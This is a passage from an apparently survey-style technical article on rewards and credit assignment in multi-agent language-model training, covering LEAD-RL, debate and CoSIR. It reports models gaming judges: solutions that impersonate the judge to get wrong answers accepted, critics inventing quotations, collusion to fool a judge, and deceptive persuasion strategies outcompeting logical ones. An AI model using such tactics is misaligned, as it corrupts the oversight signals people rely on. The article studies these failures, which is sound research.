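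LEAD-RL next multiplies each signal by a weight w, which declines from 0.4 to 0.2, and divides the result by the number of workers in the run with a nonzero signal. If a team with four neutral workers fails when w is 0.4, each receives −0.1. If three are helpful and one is harmful, the harmful one receives the full −0.4. This concentrates the penalty on the right worker if the label is correct, but it also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. To limit that effect, Wu and colleagues treat a helpful or harmful label as neutral if the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

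The LEAD-RL paper describes the rule as filtering credit rather than adding a process reward. The rule leaves the team's score unchanged but changes what training favors. If the team succeeds half the time regardless of what a worker writes, the shared signal averages zero for every kind of report, while LEAD-RL's signal averages +0.5 for helpful reports and −0.5 for harmful ones, before weighting.

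The judge's preference can outweigh the team's result. Suppose a worker writes in two styles equally often. The judge labels the first style neutral, and the team succeeds 60% of the time after it. The judge labels the second style helpful, but the team succeeds only 50% of the time after it. After standardization, the average signal is about +0.10 for the first style and +0.45 for the second, so training favors the second style even though the team fails more often with it. The method therefore depends on the judge's labels matching what helps the team.

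Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Ling-3-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, on BrowseComp. Three of them were trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, which had already learned from example runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
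| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, shared signal | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL beat the shared signal by 2.49 points but the starting model by only 0.99. With 1,266 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. LEAD-RL's training record also covers 60 updates, compared with 34 for the shared signal and 35 for the orchestrator alone. Because Wu and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from each run, the longer run may have had an advantage.

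The reduction in critical steps is harder to explain by the length of training. At update 30, LEAD-RL and the shared signal had almost the same accuracy on the training questions (55.2% and 55.1%), but LEAD-RL used 132 critical steps per question and the shared signal used 226. No part of the reward penalized long searches. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce the need for corrective searches, but they did not test this.

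The shares of helpful and harmful reports are weaker evidence, because they come from the same kind of judgment that shaped training. Workers may have become more useful, or may have learned to write reports the judge prefers. The harmful label also covers honest mistakes, so a rate of 9.87% does not measure deliberate sabotage.

### Frozen or joint training

Freezing the workers prevents training from penalizing them for the orchestrator's mistakes. It also prevents them from learning to idle, mislead the orchestrator or optimize for a judge's score, although they may already do so. The orchestrator receives all the credit and blame, including blame for errors it could not have prevented. Those errors add noise to its training signal, but on average it still learns to get the best results from these particular workers, for example by giving them smaller subtasks or checking their reports.

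Frozen workers can't adapt to the orchestrator, and deployment may pair it with different workers. Moonshot trained its orchestrator with frozen workers, small ones first and larger ones later, while *Kimi K2.5* describes the workers in its tests as based on K2.5. An orchestrator that has learned to divide work finely for weak workers may divide it too finely for strong ones. Wu and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch when the orchestrator and workers share weights. If training updates the model only as an orchestrator, and the developer then uses the new weights for both roles, the workers change without being trained for their role. Wu and colleagues' orchestrator-only version lost 2.11 points, which is consistent with this explanation but close to what chance could produce.

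Joint training lets both the orchestrator and the workers adapt, but its value may depend on the workers' reward signal. Hong and colleagues found that joint training beat keeping the workers frozen when half of each worker's reward came from a grade for its report. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, joint training on a shared signal was only 0.61 points better than training the orchestrator alone, and the share of helpful reports fell by about six points. The experiments also differed in models, tests and weight sharing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the workers' signal. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also covers both setups, training a supervisor over frozen sub-agents and, in an additional test, training both.

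Joint training can also become unstable in more ways. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed in a team with separate weights, where each agent's behavior could drift independently. Using separate baselines prevented the collapse, but these baselines don't measure whether an agent's work helped, so a search agent that returns useless pages in a successful run still receives a positive signal.

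None of these experiments tested whether a worker withheld useful information, or whether it did less because another agent's work would earn the reward. To begin to distinguish idle workers from useless tasks, a developer could give the same subtask to an untrained copy of the worker and let the orchestrator continue from each report. If the team does better with the copy's report, training has probably made the worker less useful. If neither report changes the result, the orchestrator's choice of task is the first thing to check.

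## Rewards in debate and team discussion

Researchers use the word "debate" for two arrangements. In one, agents argue opposite sides before a judge, and each is rewarded individually for winning, so their rewards conflict by design. In the other, agents discuss a question as colleagues and try to agree on an answer, usually with a shared reward or an instruction to reach consensus.

### Why opponents can't both gain

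Suppose Alice gives an answer, Bob argues against it, and a judge accepts it with probability r. If Alice's reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r, their rewards always add up to 1. This is equivalent to a zero-sum game, since subtracting ½ from each reward makes the total 0 without changing the incentives. Anything that raises one reward lowers the other by the same amount, so no joint plan can benefit both. Deals across several debates can't benefit both either, because the total is still fixed (10 over ten debates, for example).

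Bob therefore has a reason to expose Alice's mistakes. If pointing one out lowers r from 0.8 to 0.2, Bob gains 0.6. But if Alice is right and a false accusation lowers r from 0.8 to 0.6, Bob still gains 0.2. Bob benefits from anything that lowers Alice's score, the same incentive that encourages sabotage under relative pay. Debate works only if true objections persuade the judge more than false ones do.

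Other terms in the reward can give debaters a reason to collude again. Suppose a developer deducts 0.05 for a long message, and a debater who writes a long message against a short one wins 60% of the time. If both write long messages, each receives 0.45 on average. Neither will switch to a short message alone, because that would earn only 0.40. But if both write short messages, each receives 0.50, so both gain by agreeing to do so, and the judge gets less information.

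Letting the critic choose a side also changes the incentives. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. The models did not train on these debates. If they had, and the critic had earned reward whenever the judge sided with it, both models could have earned reward when the critic endorsed a wrong answer.

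Two debaters may also share an aim that their rewards don't capture. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion against humans as a clear failure mode of debate. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that misaligned models could easily collude to fool a judge. They argue for starting debate training with models that don't yet do this, so that training can discourage collusion before it develops.

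A critic that doesn't try to win is no use either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. A proposer repeatedly answers one question, choosing between two answers and two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge always reaches the right answer. With the weak one, the critic's reply decides the verdict. The proposer starts with a random choice and changes it only after losing. If the critic always agrees, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and it then never changes because it never loses. If the critic always objects, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

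### When the judge can use an objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge programs and solutions to visual puzzles. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers after reading only the proposer's output. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) |
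|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of checking it. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the results can't show whether either condition is enough alone.

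Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

### Training Alice and Bob

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, tested opposed rewards in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticized the solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25, apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques.

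Both debaters were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. To train a turn, the program sampled several versions of that turn from the same point in the debate and ran each debate to the end, much as C3 does. It trained the model on Alice's texts with Alice's reward and on Bob's texts with Bob's. Using the sum of the two rewards for every text would have taught the model nothing about winning, because that sum is always 1.

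The two roles came to oppose each other. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Training also overrode an instruction for Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but eventually reached about the same peak as usual.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone, one using the judge's votes and the other using the reference answers. The debate runs used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

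| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, judge's votes | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's reward kept rising |
| Alice and Bob, judge's votes | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Alice alone, reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two single-player peaks. The two-point difference comes from three single-player runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The stable accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

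Debate also took longer to reach its peak. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to learn how to exploit a judge, so part of debate's apparent stability could come from slower training. They report no single-player run at the lower rate. However, slower training alone would not obviously raise the peak, and Alice's solutions also changed in kind.

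### What Alice and Bob learned about the judge

When Alice trained alone, its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. Alice answered 128, adding that Bob couldn't find flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The judge accepted this answer, although it left out cases where the secretary had already typed the ninth letter or received it later in the afternoon, which bring the total to 704.

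Alice's individual reward for persuasion was the share of the judge's votes, whether or not Bob took part. With this reward and no opponent, Alice learned to imitate approval. Kenton and colleagues did not see this late in debate training, although Alice still took unjustified shortcuts.

Bob had the last word and also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. If every solution loses, right and wrong ones receive the same reward, so Alice cannot learn from the verdict. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but it may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Bob still quibbled over the wording of problems and, at the 150-word limit, used bold type and emphatic language.

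Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate lies from Bob because a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer. This is reasonable only if his lies don't mislead the judge often enough to spoil Alice's training.

When the judge was weaker, with no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply helped this judge stay accurate for longer, even though Alice's replies also became more aggressive. The extra turn did not help the standard judge.

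Opposed rewards did not help when the competitors couldn't criticize each other. In another preliminary test, the judge compared two solutions, giving 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

### Strategies evolved for persuasion or truth

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported benefits from training models to win debates. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved the debaters' prompts while keeping the models' weights fixed. They compared selecting prompts for winning debates with selecting them for helping the judge find the truth.

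Reedi and colleagues started with 35 debate strategies in seven styles, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model read a story and defended different answers to a question about it, while a third copy judged the debate without seeing the story. In each of 20 generations, they dropped half the strategies and had a model write variants of the rest.

The experiment compared an individual reward for persuasion with a shared reward for truth. For persuasion, a strategy's rating depended on its own wins, while for truth, two opposing strategies formed a team whose rating depended on whether the judge chose the right answer. The table gives accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones, in percentage points, so a lower number means the strategies transferred better.

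| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the 72-billion-parameter model with five questions and the 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from just three training questions and three test questions.

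A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Selection for truth uses the correct answers to the training questions, so it can favor strategies that happen to suit those questions. Selection for persuasion doesn't use those answers, so it can't overfit to them. Reedi and colleagues also found that persuasion often matched or beat truth in accuracy on new questions, which is stronger evidence in its favor. But they gave the model that wrote new strategies different instructions in the two conditions, so the rating rule wasn't the only difference.

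Rewarding persuasion also encouraged dishonesty. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimize for persuasion alone.

### Agreement without information

Training agents on a shared reward for agreement can favor copying or a fixed answer over honest reporting. Suppose two agents investigate yes-or-no questions independently, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each receives a reward of 1 if their final answers match. If both report what they found, they agree 58% of the time. If one always copies the other, or both always answer "yes", they agree every time. The correct-consensus reward in *COSAC* gives nothing for agreeing on a wrong answer, but it requires a grader with access to the right one.

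In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal judge can't do better after a search for consensus has removed disagreements from the transcript, and does worse if those disagreements would have improved its verdict.

They also show that opposed rewards don't guarantee an informative debate. If the judge ignores what the debaters write, neither gains by writing anything informative, and if their messages contain no information, the judge is right to ignore them. This outcome is stable, though not the only possible one. They rank collaboration first overall, consensus second and competition last, but they compare the worst stable outcome of competition with the best ones of the other two, so the ranking can't show that competition is usually worse.

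In one set of experiments, pairs of different models looked for errors in other models' responses, using prompts that encouraged competition, consensus or collaboration. No model was trained on these goals. In four of six pairs, competing models scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. Pairs seeking consensus scored near the average of the two models, because the stronger one often gave up a correct judgment. Only collaborating pairs beat the better single model on average. The collaboration prompt also asked agents to check quotations, look for flaws in their own claims and state their confidence, so the shared goal may not explain all of the gain.

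### Rewarding useful information

With their method, CoSIR, Chen, Lin and colleagues rewarded agents for informing one another, not for agreeing. Each agent in their task sees only part of a table rating several options. In some versions, the ratings that all agents see favor a wrong option, and the right one takes the lead only when the agents pool their private ratings. A team that relies only on the shared ratings will therefore agree on the wrong option.

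CoSIR scores three kinds of output separately. The team's total is the sum of the −log₂ probabilities that the team assigns to the right option, and it falls as agents learn useful facts.

| Output | Basis of the score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | How much it lowers the team's total | A lucky guess or a repeated false report earns no positive information score, and each statement has a small cost |
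| Request | How much a truthful reply would lower the total | The requester must lack the rating, and a teammate must have it |
| Private answer | The probability that the chosen option is best on the agent's information, plus the share of option totals it calculated correctly | The program uses the ratings the agent has received, not the hidden ones |

CoSIR doesn't penalize an agent for sharing a fact that temporarily makes the right option look worse, such as that option's one poor rating. It also scores a request when the agent makes it, so a teammate's failure to reply doesn't reduce the score.

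An agent has no reason to follow the majority in its private answer. If the evidence gives option A a 70% chance of being best and option B a 30% chance, choosing A earns a reward of 0.7 and choosing B earns 0.3, whatever the agent's teammates choose. The agent can earn the 0.7 even if A later turns out to be wrong.

The table gives the average scores behind CoSIR's lead over training on the team's final outcome, across seven other collaboration tasks.

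| Model | Before training | Team-outcome reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

One of the seven tasks tests how well a model answers under the influence of its peers. With Qwen3-4B, training on the team outcome lowered the score on this task from 46.2 to 41.9, while CoSIR raised it to 47.7. The differences were smaller for the other two models.

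On a task where agents hold private facts, the share of those facts they disclosed rose with CoSIR from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B. Chen, Lin and colleagues report these changes only for CoSIR, so it isn't clear whether training on the team outcome would also have increased disclosure.

### Choosing between opposition and cooperation

Whether Bob should oppose Alice depends partly on whether she is right. The table shows how four hypothetical messages from Bob would change his reward under three schemes. With shared approval, both agents receive r. With a correct-verdict reward, both receive the probability that the judge reaches the right conclusion.

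| Bob's message | Change in r | Opposed reward | Shared approval | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes an error in a wrong answer | 0.8 to 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Endorses a wrong answer | 0.5 to 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Supports a right answer with a new fact | 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Makes a false accusation against a right answer | 0.8 to 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

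The opposed reward encourages the right behavior when Alice is wrong, and shared approval encourages it when Alice is right. The opposed reward is therefore most useful when both agents could gain by deceiving a weak grader. A correct-verdict reward works in all four cases, but the developer has to know the right answers during training.

Even with those answers, Bob may struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and Bob improved only slowly. Bob did learn to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded directly for that, so progress was probably slow because the judge was hard to persuade.

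Opposed rewards do little harm when both sides have the same information. In the mathematics debates, Alice could supply any fact that supported a right answer, so Bob's silence did not matter. If only Bob knows such a fact, an opposed reward encourages Bob to withhold it. A team like the one Jha and colleagues trained would fail under this reward, because each agent held a number that the others needed.

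Lechner and colleagues prove that cooperation can also make learning easier. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents that each minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. The task mixes one question that has an unknown answer with many others where the proposer must guess which argument will survive an objection. The proposer can lose half its debates through this guessing alone, so answering the unknown question at random doesn't make its worst case any worse. But it could learn that answer from a single verdict without doing any worse. Opponents can therefore learn in this example, but a good worst-case record in debate doesn't guarantee that they will.

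Cooperation still depends on a reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues construct tasks where cooperating agents make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the number of mistakes becomes proportional to k · d if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. A learner that sees the labels directly makes only about k extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly, when k labels are wrong.

A developer could combine the two arrangements by training a team of agents on r to produce an answer together, and training a separate critic on 1 − r. No deal between the critic and a team member could then raise both their rewards. The team members could share their private facts freely, as long as the critic didn't hold any that they needed.
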